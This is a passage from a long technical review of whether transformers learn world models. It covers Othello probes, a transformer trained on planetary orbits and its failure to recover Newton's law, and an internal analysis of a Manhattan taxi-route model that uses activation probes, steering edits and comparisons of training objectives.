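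They report strong correlations between the ratio and performance on these questions, and conclude that models with better probe scores transfer better. But they give the correlations without a sign, and the correlations are negative, which contradicts that conclusion. Across the ten networks in the table, the correlation between the ratio and accuracy is about −0.48, −0.65 and −0.96 for the three questions, matching the published sizes of 0.477, 0.653 and 0.960. Networks with a higher ratio therefore tended to do worse. Much of this comes from the RNN with random weights, whose D-IB of 0.99 makes its ratio very large. But among the pretrained models, the RNN also has the highest ratio and the lowest accuracy on every question.

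R-IB alone does better, correlating positively with accuracy over the same ten networks (0.53, 0.59 and 0.77). This is modest support for the probe from a small sample.

The table also qualifies the earlier result for the transformer. Pretraining did not improve its R-IB and lowered its D-IB, yet raised its accuracy on disc majority from 75.4% to 95.6%. In pretraining, the network learned something that helps it answer a question about the board, but the probe did not detect it.

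### Continuous states and planetary orbits

In some worlds the state is a list of continuous quantities, such as a planet's position and velocity. Two prefixes then almost never lead to exactly the same state, and the probe has to ask how similar a model's predictions should be. It gets the answer from an oracle, a simple learner that receives the true state and fits the same small datasets. For each pair of inputs, let $d$ be the distance between the model's two predictions and $d^*$ the distance between the oracle's. The experimenter sorts the pairs into bins by $d^*$ and computes

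$$\text{IB}(b) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,d \mid d^* \text{ is in bin } b\,\right].$$

If the model extrapolates as the oracle does, a graph of these averages against $d^*$ follows the diagonal.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues applied this to a transformer with 109 million parameters, trained on 10 million simulated solar systems. Each sequence gives the planets' coordinates at regular intervals, each rounded to one of 7,000 bins. The model predicted positions with an R² above 0.9999. A high R² is easy to reach here because planets move little between observations. Judging by the published errors, simply repeating the last position would score above 0.99. But the transformer's squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than this rule's, so it had learned a great deal about orbits.

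The researchers then fine-tuned the model on 100 small datasets whose outputs were linear functions of masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The model often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar states.

For a more concrete test, they gave the model 1% of the true force vectors along the orbits of our own solar system and had it predict the rest, which it did poorly. Finally, they fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force in thousands of two-body systems and used symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits the data, to find the law behind its predictions. Newton's law is $F \propto m_1 m_2 / r^2$. They ran the search on five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, all nonsensical. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't include distance. The same search found Newton's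 law all five times when they ran it on the predictions of an oracle that received the true state.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues say the transformer extrapolates as if it constructed a different law for each sample. But all five sets of predictions came from one fine-tuned network, so the law inside it cannot have changed between samples. A formula search on inaccurate predictions can return a different answer whenever the points change. The oracle shows that the search works on accurate predictions, but not that it gives a stable answer on inaccurate ones. The five formulas are therefore good evidence that the predictions don't follow Newton's law, but weak evidence about the rules the network uses instead.

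The oracle also had an easier task. The force depends on the planet's mass, but the positions barely reveal that mass because it hardly affects the planet's orbit around a much heavier star. The transformer was given only two labelled forces from each test system. This difference cannot be the whole explanation, because a transformer trained on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, whose motions reveal both masses, did no better.

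### From Kepler to Newton

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) identifies one possible cause of the failure in how the orbit model receives its input. Each of the 7,000 bins is a separate token, and the vectors for neighbouring bins are unrelated at the start of training, so the network has to learn from the data which bins are close together. In the released model, a linear readout of position from these vectors had an R² of only about 0.86, and a circular orbit appeared as four fuzzy clouds. Later layers may represent position more accurately, since the model probably couldn't predict so well if it confused nearby bins throughout.

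Liu and colleagues then trained new transformers with three changes. They gave the coordinates as continuous numbers, which removed the need to learn the map. They added noise to the past positions during training, so that the model learned to correct small errors instead of letting them build up. They also varied the context length, the number of past positions the model could use. They used linear probes to look in the activations for the gravitational force, as in Newton's account, and the shape of the ellipse, as in Kepler's.

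| Context length | R² for force | R² for ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 positions | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

Two positions are enough to work out a planet's velocity, and in Newton's mechanics position and velocity determine how it moves next. A model given only two points has to predict from position and velocity. With 100 points, it can fit an ellipse and continue along it. The models with longer contexts also predicted more accurately, so training for prediction alone does not favor computing forces over fitting a curve.

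The study shows that an ordinary transformer can come to represent gravitational forces. It also gives a better description of what a model with a long context may have learned, which is the ellipse of the planet's orbit. The planet's position and velocity determine the ellipse and its place on it, and the reverse is also true if the star's mass is known. A network that tracks the ellipse therefore has much the same information in another form, but it may look incoherent in a test built around Newton's variables.

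Liu and colleagues didn't repeat the fine-tuning experiments, so their results don't overturn the original finding. Their data are also simpler, with one planet, one time step and a star of constant mass. A network trained on such data cannot learn how force depends on the star's mass, which is part of the law that Vafa, Chang and colleagues were looking for.

The high R² for force needs some caution too. If $\Delta t$ is the time between observations, a planet's position $r$ and acceleration $a$ satisfy approximately

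$$r_{t+1} \approx 2r_t - r_{t-1} + a_t\,\Delta t^2.$$

The acceleration is therefore close to a linear combination of the next position and the last two positions. If a network predicts the next position well and still holds the last two in its activations, a linear probe can recover the components of the force even if the network never computes them. Editing the represented force and checking whether the predicted orbit changes accordingly would settle whether the network does compute it.

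Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, returned to fine-tuning. They gave transformers 25 force labels per orbit and measured the cosine between predicted and true force directions, which is 1 when they coincide. A plain next-token model averaged 0.337 over 16 combinations of planet and time step. A model trained on positions relative to the star, and also trained to predict how its own activations change over time, averaged 0.544. Most of the improvement remained when the star's mass was doubled without new labels (0.271 for the plain model against 0.413). Built-in assumptions thus help with transfer as well as with what a probe can read. But 0.544 is still far from the 1 that Newton's law would give, and the comparison uses only one training run per model. The mass test is also limited, because the direction of the force doesn't depend on mass. The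 model that learned forces best was not the one that forecast orbits best under ordinary conditions.

### Missing or unused

A model may fail after fine-tuning because it has no world model, or because fine-tuning doesn't make use of the one it has. Vafa, Chang and colleagues also tested o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, leading language models of 2025, by giving them orbits with a few force values in the prompt, without saying that the values were forces. Most of the predictions were poor, and symbolic regression did not recover Newton's law from them. Newton's law was certainly in these models' training text, so their failure shows only that they didn't apply it here.

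Probing the inside of a network gives similar evidence for Othello. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), a linear probe read the board from a transformer trained on Othello games with 99.4% accuracy. After the directions it used were removed, a newly trained probe scored 33%, which is chance when a square has three possible states. That network clearly encodes the board, although a transformer trained on the same kind of data has an R-IB of only 0.70.

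*Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (Park, 2026) shows that fine-tuning can fail to add new places to a map the model already has. Park trained a transformer on seven kinds of geometric question about 5,075 real cities, without giving it their coordinates, and a linear probe could read the coordinates from its activations. Park then fine-tuned it on questions about 100 invented cities in the Atlantic. After fine-tuning on angles, the model could use the new cities in the other kinds of question too, but after fine-tuning on distances, it could use them only for distances. When the fine-tuning data included distances, the probe's errors in locating the new cities were nearly ten times as large as when it didn't. The cities' location doesn't explain these errors, because a model that had the invented cities in its original training data placed them as accurately as any others.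 The networks are small, and Park doesn't identify the mechanism.

Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, call a representation inert in a context if a probe can decode it but it plays no causal role in the model's response. They gave open-weight language models a random walk over words arranged in a hidden grid, and the models' activations came to reflect the grid. The models then had to infer a rule such as "two steps down" from examples. On a four-by-four grid, their best accuracy was about 40%, but some exceeded 75% when the prompt stated each word's coordinates. The models could therefore infer the rule but not reliably apply it to a layout they had worked out themselves. The experiment involved no fine-tuning, so gradient descent isn't the only obstacle to using what a network represents.

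Fine-tuning could also damage the knowledge it is supposed to reveal. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) argues that invasive adaptation corrupts a model's latent physics. But states that a probe can read often help later learning. In *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance*, Gupta and Leslie (2025) trained transformers on Rubik's Cubes and found that models gained more from later reinforcement learning when a probe could read the cube's state from them more accurately.

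One way to tell whether a network lacks the relevant knowledge or fine-tuning fails to use it is to freeze the network and train only a linear readout on the same few labels. If the readout learns the task and full fine-tuning doesn't, the knowledge was present and fine-tuning didn't use it. If both fail, the network may still represent the state in a form that a linear readout can't use. For the Othello transformers, the evidence already suggests that fine-tuning uses only part of what the models know. For the released orbit model, the question is open. Its accurate forecasts require detailed information about each orbit, but nobody has shown that it represents forces.

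## Finding the cause of failure inside the taxi model

Like a failed fine-tuning test, the impossible map of Manhattan could mean either that the network lacks the relevant knowledge or that it doesn't use it. The random-walk taxi model may contain the wrong streets, or it may contain the right ones but fail to track the taxi's location. Beckmann and colleagues argued for the second explanation in a September 2026 analysis of the network's activations.

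*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes three levels of evidence about a model: its behaviour, the information its activations encode, and whether that information causes the behaviour. The compression and distinction tests provide evidence at the first level, and a state probe provides it at the second. Vafa and colleagues had already used a state probe to read the taxi's intersection with 99% accuracy. In the new study, Beckmann and colleagues added evidence at the third level by editing the activations and observing how the model's moves changed.

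### Moving the taxi inside the network

The model has 48 layers. At each token it computes a vector of 1,600 numbers, and each layer adds to this vector before the next layer reads it. To find the part that represents a particular intersection, Beckmann and colleagues took many rides that had just reached that intersection and averaged their vectors at one layer. The rides had different routes and destinations, so the effects of those differences largely cancel out. Subtracting the average over all positions, $\bar c$, leaves what is specific to the intersection:

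$$u_v = c_v - \bar c.$$

In this formula, $c_v$ is the average for intersection $v$, and $u_v$ is the intersection vector, a direction in activation space that represents $v$. To read the taxi's position during a new ride, they found the intersection whose average was closest to the current vector. At layer 18, this was correct 99.7% of the time. In a larger sample of unseen rides, they decoded 99.6% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy.

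To test whether the model uses this information, they edited it. Suppose that X and T are intersections next to the same destination, which lies east of X and north of T. The model receives an origin, the destination and one move that takes the taxi to X, so it should now choose E. At layer 11, the experimenter replaces the activation vector $h$ with

$$h + 1.5\,u_T - 1.5\,u_X,$$

which suppresses the signal for X and adds the signal for T. If the later layers rely on this signal, the model should choose N, as though the taxi were at T.

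In 200 such scenes, the model chose the move for T 93% of the time after the edit and never without it. With random intersection vectors, it chose that move 8% of the time. Across all 24,877 available scenes, the edit worked in most scenes for 94.0% of the 4,202 testable intersections. This is much stronger evidence of causal use than there is for the chess models, whose decoded boards had little apparent role in their moves. But every scene is one move into a ride and one move from the destination, so the edits don't show how well the signal works late in a long ride.

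### Reading the streets

A street map has to record which moves are legal at each intersection and where each move leads. To test legality, Beckmann and colleagues passed each intersection's average vector at layer 31 to the model's final output step, skipping the remaining layers. They counted a move as legal if it received more than 1% of the probability. The moves they counted matched the true set of legal moves exactly at 99.4% of intersections, compared with 9.6% for always guessing the most common set. At least for the eight moves, predictions from the average vectors therefore come close to exact next-token prediction, the condition that guarantees recovery. The vectors in individual rides can be much noisier than the average.

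They used two tests to find out where the moves lead. The steering test used an artificial prompt with an origin, a destination, a slot for the current position and one move. They replaced the activations before the move with averages over many rides to remove the details of any particular trip. They then added the vector for one intersection at the position slot, ran the model on the move, and checked which intersection vector's activation increased the most. For 76.6% of 8,934 streets, that vector was for the correct next intersection out of 4,516 candidates. For 93.3%, the correct one was among the top five.

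The second test trains eight linear probes, one for each compass direction. Given the activations from an ordinary ride, each probe predicts the vector of the intersection the taxi would reach by going in that direction, whether or not it does. On intersections left out of the probes' training, the prediction was closest to the correct next intersection for 89.2% of legal moves. Probes trained on shuffled answers were right 0.03% of the time.

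Each test has a weakness. The intersection vectors also encode latitude and longitude, which a linear readout can predict with an R² of 0.988, so a probe might get some answers right by, for example, picking the nearest intersection to the north. The steering test avoids this problem because it doesn't train a probe, but its prompt is unlike a real ride. When Beckmann and colleagues trained a smaller model, its top-five steering score fell from 59.3% to 32.2% between 30,000 and 300,000 updates, while its score on the street probes rose from 72.4% to 82.6%. They conclude that a high steering score is evidence that the model encodes the streets, but a low score is not evidence that it doesn't.

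Together, the tests make it very likely that the random-walk model contains a mostly correct street map. Neither test recovered every street, so the tests can't show that the map is complete or that it contains no false streets.

### Keeping track of the taxi and its goal

The model finds the taxi's position by relying on its own earlier estimates, whereas a program could start at the origin and follow every move in the prefix. When Beckmann and colleagues removed the position information from all earlier moves in rides of 27 to 34 moves, the accuracy of the current position fell from 99.8% to 14.8%. Keeping only the most recent earlier position raised it to 60.0%, keeping the last six to 91.7%, and keeping the last twenty to 99.2%. Removing the information about the moves themselves left the accuracy at 99.0%.

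The model also has to choose among the legal moves. To find out how, they sorted positions into 16 groups by the direction of the destination and averaged the activations in each group. They used these averages to construct a plane in activation space where the angle gives the destination's bearing, with a median error of 18.1°. They call this representation the goal compass. When they set the angle to a chosen bearing at every move, the taxi travelled in that direction, with a median deviation of 18.1° over rides of up to 12 moves.

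Removing the goal compass had a very different effect from confusing the taxi's position. On trips of 18 to 32 moves, the share that reached the destination fell from 94% to 23%, but 99.5% of moves were still legal. Removing a random plane changed nothing. The model therefore represents legal moves and the way to the goal separately, and a fault in one need not affect the other.

The random-walk model can produce fairly direct routes, although it was trained on wandering ones. The researchers found a direction in activation space that controls how much its routes meander. On trips of 10 to 25 moves, changing the activations along this direction shortened the average successful route from 3.72 to 1.26 times the length of the shortest path, while the share of rides that reached the destination fell from 94.7% to 88.6%. The model could hardly find such direct routes this often if its map were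 badly wrong.

### Overlapping intersections

The model has to represent thousands of intersections with vectors of 1,600 numbers. At most 1,600 directions in such a space can be at right angles to each other, so some of the intersection vectors have to overlap, which researchers call superposition. The overlap is much greater than it has to be, since 244 dimensions contain 90% of the variation among 4,516 intersection vectors. The average angle between a vector and its nearest neighbour is 48.1°.

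An angle of 48.1° corresponds to a cosine similarity of about 0.67. If the true intersection's signal has a strength of 500, its nearest neighbour reads about 334, a gap of 166. If the true signal weakens to 171, the neighbour's reading falls to 114 and the gap shrinks to 57. Other activity in the same dimensions typically shifts each intersection's reading by about 50 in either direction, so when the signal is weak, the wrong intersection can have the highest reading even though every intersection vector is correct.

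Beckmann and colleagues treat this other activity as noise. To check, they averaged it over 24 visits to the same intersection, which reduced it to 30% of its size on a single visit. Pure noise would have fallen to about 21%, so most of the activity does vary randomly between visits, but some of it has a structure they haven't explained.

Many confusions do little harm because intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar vectors. The researchers call this affordance packing. They sorted the intersections into 104 groups by their legal moves and found that 91% of vectors were closer to their own group's average than to any other group's. This figure is somewhat too high for small groups because each average includes the vector being tested. A fairer measure is how often the nearest other vector belongs to an intersection with the same legal moves, which is 61% of the time,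 still far above chance.

Suppose the taxi is at an intersection where only N and E are legal, and the model confuses it with another intersection where the same moves are legal. The model's next move will still be legal, and the earlier positions can then correct its estimate of the taxi's location before the confusion causes an illegal move. In rides between random pairs of intersections, the model ranked the wrong intersection highest at 1.5% of steps, and it recovered within five moves about two thirds of the time.

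### How a ride leaves the map

The remaining confusions can produce illegal moves. Beckmann and colleagues examined 1,681 of these moves and sorted most of them into four types. For each type, they also measured how much of the probability of illegal moves disappeared when they cleared the noise but kept the signal for the true intersection:

| What happens in the activations | Share of illegal moves | Illegal probability removed |
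|---|---|---|
| A wrong intersection that overlaps with the true one has the highest reading | 25% | 80% |
| The true intersection has the highest reading, but others still promote illegal moves | 24% | 90% |
| The signal is so weak that an almost unrelated intersection has the highest reading | 29% | 63% |
| A signal to give up and stop is also active | 16% | 74% |

Most of the rest occurred because random sampling picked an illegal move, even though the model gave such moves less than 0.1% of the probability.

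They also caused the failure on purpose. In rides where the model had the right position, weakening the signal and adding noise made it choose illegal moves. In another experiment, they pushed the activations towards a wrong intersection at 400 positions late in successful rides. The model's top move became illegal in up to 48% of cases, and all of these moves were legal at that intersection. Pushing in random directions caused illegal moves in up to 12% of cases.

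These experiments are good evidence that errors in the represented position cause illegal moves. The study's stronger claim, that the failures come from interference between overlapping intersections, fits some cases better than others. In the third row of the table, the winning wrong intersection barely overlaps with the true one, and removing it eliminates only 34% of the probability on illegal moves, while restoring the true signal eliminates 75%. A weak true signal therefore describes these failures better than interference does.

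The signal for the current intersection is weaker when the destination is farther away and when the route so far is more surprising. When the researchers replaced a nearby destination with a distant one and kept the origin and moves the same, the signal weakened in about 87% of cases. They don't know why the model learned to do this.

### Rereading the map

The routes used to draw the impossible map begin a median of 32 moves from their destination, compared with 9 for training routes, so the taxi is more often still far from its destination after many moves. Positions with at least 60 moves behind them and at least 20 to go make up 0.1% of positions in ordinary rides. In rides between random pairs, they make up 5.4% of positions but account for 57.4% of the moves off the street map. Such a move is more than 20 times as likely at these positions as elsewhere.

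This concentration is another reason the 2024 control with randomly relabelled moves does not rule out localisation errors, since the control spreads its errors over routes regardless of each stretch's difficulty. Intersections with similar vectors may also be far apart on the map, so a model that mistakes one for another may make moves that belong at a distant intersection.

A better control would give a simulated taxi the true map and make it lose its place as often as the model does and in the same circumstances. One could then draw the simulated taxi's map with the original algorithm and compare it with the model's. Beckmann and colleagues didn't do this, so their explanation of the false streets is plausible but indirect. Unusually long trips also can't explain all the moves off the map, because 43% of them happened outside the most difficult region.

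### Rereading the detours

The reanalysis of the detour test used the hardest condition, in which an adversary replaces about three quarters of the moves with the model's least likely legal move. A single forced move did not noticeably disrupt the represented position. Both the signal and the noise changed about as much after forced moves as after moves the model had chosen.

The damage builds up because the least likely move nearly always leads away from the destination. After many such moves, the taxi has taken a long, improbable route and is still far from its destination, and both are associated with a weaker signal. Positions with at least 40 moves made and at least 20 remaining made up 32.3% of positions in the detour rides, compared with 0.4% in ordinary rides. As before, clearing the noise or restoring the signal made illegal moves less likely. In about half of the illegal moves,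 the signal was almost lost, so superposition explains less here than it does for the map.

This account fits the original results, where the random-walk model handled occasional detours well and failed often only when detours made up most of the trip.

### Rereading the compression test

Beckmann and colleagues decoded the intersection at the end of each prefix from the model's activations. They checked 146 pairs of prefixes that lead to the same intersection, including 94 on which the model failed the compression test. Both prefixes decoded to the correct intersection in every pair, so the failures may have a cause other than the model not representing the two prefixes as leading to the same intersection.

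They argue that the failures arise later, as the model continues the ride. Part of their evidence is the experiment with fixed prefixes, in which moving the destination farther away cut the compression score from 0.983 to 0.167, even though both prefixes still decoded correctly in all but one of the 420 cases. Longer continuations give a pair more chances to fail, but length can't be the whole explanation. In the three farthest groups of destinations, the median continuation stayed between 83 and 86 moves while the score fell from 0.70 to 0.17 and the rate of illegal moves rose almost eightfold.

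Independent results support the effect of distance. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* used only pairs of intersections up to 50 moves apart, so that trouble with long-range planning would not be mistaken for a faulty map. Its ordinary next-token model scored 0.65 on compression. Beckmann and colleagues got 0.523 for the same kind of model from the same project, using the original benchmark code, which allows trips of nearly 100 moves. About a third of the pairs still failed in the milder test, so the incoherence isn't confined to the longest trips.

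Correct decoding at the end of both prefixes also doesn't mean that the model's internal state is the same after each. The strength of the position signal can differ, and the model can still draw on the earlier positions in each prefix. The researchers classified the illegal moves in the continuations but not the tokens that made each pair fail. Some pairs may have failed without any error in position, only because a legal move's probabilities after the two prefixes fell on opposite sides of the threshold.

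### Repairing the position signal

If a weak position signal causes the failures, strengthening it should improve all three results. To test this, Beckmann and colleagues computed the taxi's true position after every move and added that intersection's vector at layer 11. The last column below shows the share of the original failures that this removed.

| Test | Without the repair | With the repair | Failures removed |
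|---|---|---|---|
| Rides between random pairs with no illegal move | 91.5% | 97.3% | 68% |
| Detour rides that stop at the destination | 63.1% | 71.9% | 24% |
| Compression score | 0.524 | 0.691 | 35% |

The improvements are too large to be chance. The standard error is about 1.5 percentage points for the detour test, which used 1,000 rides, and about 0.01 for the compression test, which used 1,936 pairs. The improvements show that the later layers can turn a stronger position signal into better moves, which would be difficult if the street information they relied on were badly wrong.

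But about three quarters of the detour failures and two thirds of the compression failures remain. The repair strengthens the signal without removing the noise, so some localisation errors probably remain too. A better position signal also may not help when the model stops in the wrong place, which happened in 10.7% of detour rides. For compression, the remaining failures could include legal moves close to the threshold. The study doesn't measure how much each of these contributes, so it shows that localisation errors contribute to the low scores but not that they fully explain them.

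The repair also depends on the experimenter, who follows the taxi on the real street map and gives the model the position it is supposed to track itself. The repaired scores therefore measure what the network can do with this help, and the unaided model's scores are unchanged.

### What a failed test implies

The random-walk model still hasn't recovered Manhattan by the behavioural definition of Vafa and colleagues, because that definition has no exception for long trips or weak internal signals. The new study adds to the evidence of failure, since about 28% of the continuations sampled in its compression experiments left the street map.

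The new evidence weakens the earlier explanation that an incoherent map caused these failures. For the random-walk model, it now seems more likely that the streets in its map are mostly right and the model sometimes applies them to the wrong intersection.

Someone could reply that keeping track of the position is part of having a world model, which includes the transitions between states. If a network updates its position incorrectly after certain routes, its transitions depend on the route as well as the state, and the compression test detects this kind of inconsistency. A navigation device gives bad directions if either its maps or its position sensor is faulty. A driver should distrust it in both cases, but an engineer needs to know which part is faulty to repair it.

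Part of the disagreement is about what "world model" means. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg complain of heated conversations about world models in which it isn't clear what people are arguing about. The random-walk model probably has a world model under their definition, which requires a simple map from activations to states, but it doesn't have a coherent one under the behavioural definition.

Someone deciding whether to trust the model's directions needs its failure rate on the trips it will actually make, which a faithful internal map doesn't supply. *Position* (2026), which argues for behavioural tests of AI systems, notes that findings about a network's mechanisms are hard to turn into general descriptions of its behaviour. It also suggests that behavioural tests can identify a pattern for mechanistic research to explain, which is roughly what happened with the taxi model. The internal evidence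 is more useful for predicting whether a particular repair will work. It led to the position repair, which nobody could have designed from the compression score alone.

The faithful map doesn't yet fulfil the original hope of obtaining a street map without a survey. Beckmann and colleagues calculated the intersection vectors by following each ride on the real map, and they trained the street probes with the true next intersections. They have shown how to confirm that a network contains a known map, but not how to extract an unknown one.

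As of early December 2026, Vafa and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply.

### The models trained on shortest paths

The evidence for a faithful map comes only from models trained on random walks. Using the same methods, Beckmann and colleagues could decode 12.7% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy in the shortest-path model and 17.1% in the noisy version. Position edits worked in most scenes for 14.9% and 16.9% of intersections, respectively, and the street probes identified the correct next intersection 23.5% and 12.2% of the time. Both models still have a working goal compass, which may help explain why they do so well on ordinary trips and so badly after a detour.

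Partly because the methods differ, the decoding accuracy is lower than that of the 2024 state probe, which was right more than 90% of the time on these models. In a separate experiment on the shortest-path model, a trained probe identified the position correctly 92.3% of the time, while comparing the activations with each intersection's average was right only 53.9% of the time. The activations therefore contain information about the position that the averages don't capture well.

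Better decoding didn't give better control over the model's moves. Edits based on the trained probe succeeded in 20.5% of scenes, compared with 35.5% for edits based on the averages and 2.5% with no edit. The shortest-path models may represent position in a form that neither method can edit properly, or they may rely on position much less. There is no good evidence that these two models fail despite having a faithful map, and the original conclusion about them stands.

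## Raising the scores through data and training

The models trained on shortest paths encode far less of Manhattan than the random-walk model, so one way to raise the scores is to train on different routes. Researchers have also kept the same routes and changed what the network is trained to predict, but this raised the scores less.

### The effect of the training routes

Beckmann and colleagues ran the same internal measurements and the original benchmark code on five taxi models. Three are the 2024 models, and the other two are smaller networks from Teoh, Tomar and colleagues' *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, which compares ordinary next-token training with next-latent prediction. In the table, an intersection counts as decoded if its vector identifies it in at least 90% of cases, and a street counts as found if a probe identifies the intersection it leads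 to. The detours are adversarial and replace about three quarters of the moves.

| Training routes and objective | Parameters | Intersections decoded | Streets found | Rides with no illegal move | Detour rides completed | Compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths, next token | 89 million | 12.7% | 23.5% | 71.7% | 0.0% | 0.101 |
| Noisy shortest paths, next token | 1.5 billion | 17.1% | 12.2% | 74.7% | 0.2% | 0.054 |
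| Random walks, next token | 1.5 billion | 99.6% | 89.2% | 91.5% | 63.1% | 0.524 |
| Random walks, next token | 88 million | 99.7% | 81.9% | 96.7% | 77.5% | 0.523 |
| Random walks, next latent | 88 million | 99.9% | 94.8% | 97.3% | 78.5% | 0.556 |

The choice of routes matters more than anything else in the table. As with the distinction scores, neither size nor the amount of training explains the gap between the two 1.5-billion-parameter models. Unfamiliar routes don't explain it either, because Beckmann and colleagues tested each model's decoding on held-out rides of the kind that model was trained on.

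The street figures for the shortest-path models are harder to interpret. The same kind of probe identified even the current intersection only 50.3% of the time in one model and 33.2% in the other, so it was unlikely to identify the next intersection.

Random walks probably help because they use every exit. To predict them well, a model has to know all the legal moves at each intersection, whereas it can predict much of a shortest route from the direction of the destination and a few familiar streets. But a model trained on random walks gives wandering directions. Training on a mixture of routes might produce a model that has a good map and gives direct routes. In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues used a mixture of short routes, detours and recoveries from wrong turns on artificial networks of 100 nodes.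 But all their models for those networks received the same mixture, so the results don't show how much it helped.

### Belief states

Next-latent prediction is meant to give the network a belief state, a summary of the past that predicts the future as well as the whole past does. Suppose a network turns the first $t$ tokens into a vector $b_t$. The vector is a belief state if

$$P(x_{t+1}, \ldots, x_T \mid b_t) = P(x_{t+1}, \ldots, x_T \mid x_1, \ldots, x_t).$$

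Ordinary next-token training doesn't guarantee that a transformer's last-layer vector is a belief state, because the transformer can attend to every earlier token at each prediction. Suppose a taxi is at an intersection with a single exit and has not yet arrived. The next move is the same for every destination, so the last layer can predict it perfectly without any information about the destination. One move later, the network can get the destination from the prefix. It can therefore predict every move correctly even though the vector at the first intersection lacks the destination and so is not a belief state.

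*The Belief State Transformer* (2024) proves that a model can lack belief states even if it perfectly predicts the next token, or several future tokens separately. For example, suppose that after the token A the next two tokens are 00 or 11 with equal probability, and after B they are 01 or 10 with equal probability. In both cases, each token is 0 half the time. A network can therefore make all its separate predictions correctly from the same vector after A and after B, even though A and B have no continuation in common.

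That paper's remedy is to train a second network that reads the end of the sequence backwards. Given a prefix and a suffix with a gap between them, the two networks together learn to predict the first and last tokens of the gap. This guarantees belief states in the ideal case, but it takes a lot of compute, so Teoh and colleagues left it out of their Manhattan experiments.

### Predicting the next latent vector

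Next-latent prediction trains a small second network alongside the transformer. The finished transformer can generate sequences without it, although the small network can speed up generation by drafting tokens for the transformer to check. The small network receives the transformer's last-layer vector $h_t$ (the latent vector) and the token that actually comes next, and predicts the transformer's next latent vector:

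$$\hat h_{t+1} = p_\psi(h_t, x_{t+1}).$$

The full training loss has three parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{next token}} + \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{latent}} + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}.$$

The latent loss measures the distance between the predicted vector and the real one. The KL loss measures how much the next-token probabilities differ when the output layer takes the predicted vector as input instead of the real one. The real vector is held fixed as the target during training, because otherwise the transformer could make the latent loss small by producing nearly the same vector everywhere.

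The small network can't look back at earlier tokens, so $h_t$ has to contain all the information needed to predict $h_{t+1}$. Suppose that $h_{t+1}$ is a belief state and that both kinds of prediction are perfect. One can then use $h_t$ to draw the next token, compute $h_{t+1}$ and predict everything after that, so $h_t$ is a belief state too. The latent vector just before the last token only has to predict that token to be a belief state, and the same reasoning then applies to each earlier vector, back to the start of the sequence.

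This theorem doesn't require two routes to the same state to produce the same vector. A vector that stores the entire prefix is also a belief state, since adding one token to it gives the next vector exactly. The theorem also assumes perfect next-token prediction, which would make the compression test easy to pass even without this method if the data's probabilities depended only on the state. Experiments are needed to show whether the method helps real networks, which predict imperfectly.

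### Four objectives on the same routes

Teoh and colleagues trained four 48-layer networks on the 2024 random walks, with six passes through the data for each. They used ordinary training, next-latent prediction, and two methods that predict several tokens ahead. Multi-token prediction forecasts each future token separately. According to *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* (Teoh, 2026), it is now common in large language models, including DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3. Joint multi-token prediction forecasts each future token given the true tokens before it. All three alternatives to ordinary training predicted eight steps beyond the next token.

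| Objective | Valid routes | Compression | Random detours (75%) | Effective dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 97.0% | 0.65 | 85% | 160.1 |
| Multi-token | 98.1% | 0.64 | 95% | 57.7 |
| Joint multi-token | 97.1% | 0.32 | 87% | 215.8 |
| Next latent | 98.7% | 0.71 | 95% | 52.7 |

All four scored 100% on the next-token test. Next-latent prediction has the best compression score and ties for the best detour score, and the map drawn from its routes has fewer false streets than the other maps.

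Compression and detour success don't rise and fall together. Multi-token prediction raised detour success by ten points but did not change compression. Joint prediction halved compression, yet detour success was no worse than with ordinary training. One likely reason is that the detour test depends only on the model's top-ranked moves, while a compression pair can fail because of an unlikely token whose probability is near the acceptance threshold.

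Chance may also explain some of the differences. The detour scores are all whole percentages, which suggests that each model was tested on about 100 rides, as in the 2024 test. If so, the gap between 85% and 95% is about 2.4 standard errors, and the gap between 85% and 87% is too small to distinguish from chance.

The last column estimates how many dimensions the latent vectors effectively use. Teoh and colleagues treat a low number as a sign of a compact world model. A low number is weak evidence on its own, because a network that produced the same vector everywhere would have the lowest number possible, and multi-token prediction cut the number by almost two thirds without improving compression.

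### The independent retest

When Beckmann and colleagues ran the original benchmark code on the released small models, the advantage of next-latent prediction shrank. Its compression score was 0.556, against 0.523 for ordinary training, and its detour success was 78.5%, against 77.5%. The detour difference could easily be due to chance in a test of about 1,000 rides. If the compression test used about 1,900 pairs, like their test of the position repair, the compression difference is about two standard errors.

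The retest allows trips of nearly 100 moves, while Teoh and colleagues stopped at 50, and it uses adversarial detours instead of random ones. Both differences make the test harder, so the two sets of results are compatible. Next-latent prediction may help on shorter trips but do little for the long ones, where most failures occur.

Next-latent prediction has a clearer advantage on the internal measurements. On rides between random pairs, the ordinary small model ranked the wrong intersection highest at 0.56% of steps, compared with 0.24% for the next-latent model. The street probe improved from 81.9% to 94.8%. Position edits worked about equally well in both models.

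The retest also casts doubt on localisation errors as the main cause of the compression failures. The large random-walk model ranks the wrong intersection highest at 1.52% of steps, nearly three times as often as the small ordinary model, and completes fewer detour rides. Yet the large model's compression score is 0.524 and the small model's is 0.523. If localisation errors were the main cause, the small model should have scored noticeably higher.

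It isn't clear why the small model handles detours better. It has a seventeenth of the parameters but processed six times as many training tokens (28.4 billion). Beckmann and colleagues suggest that the longer training may explain part of its advantage.

### Predicting several tokens on shortest routes

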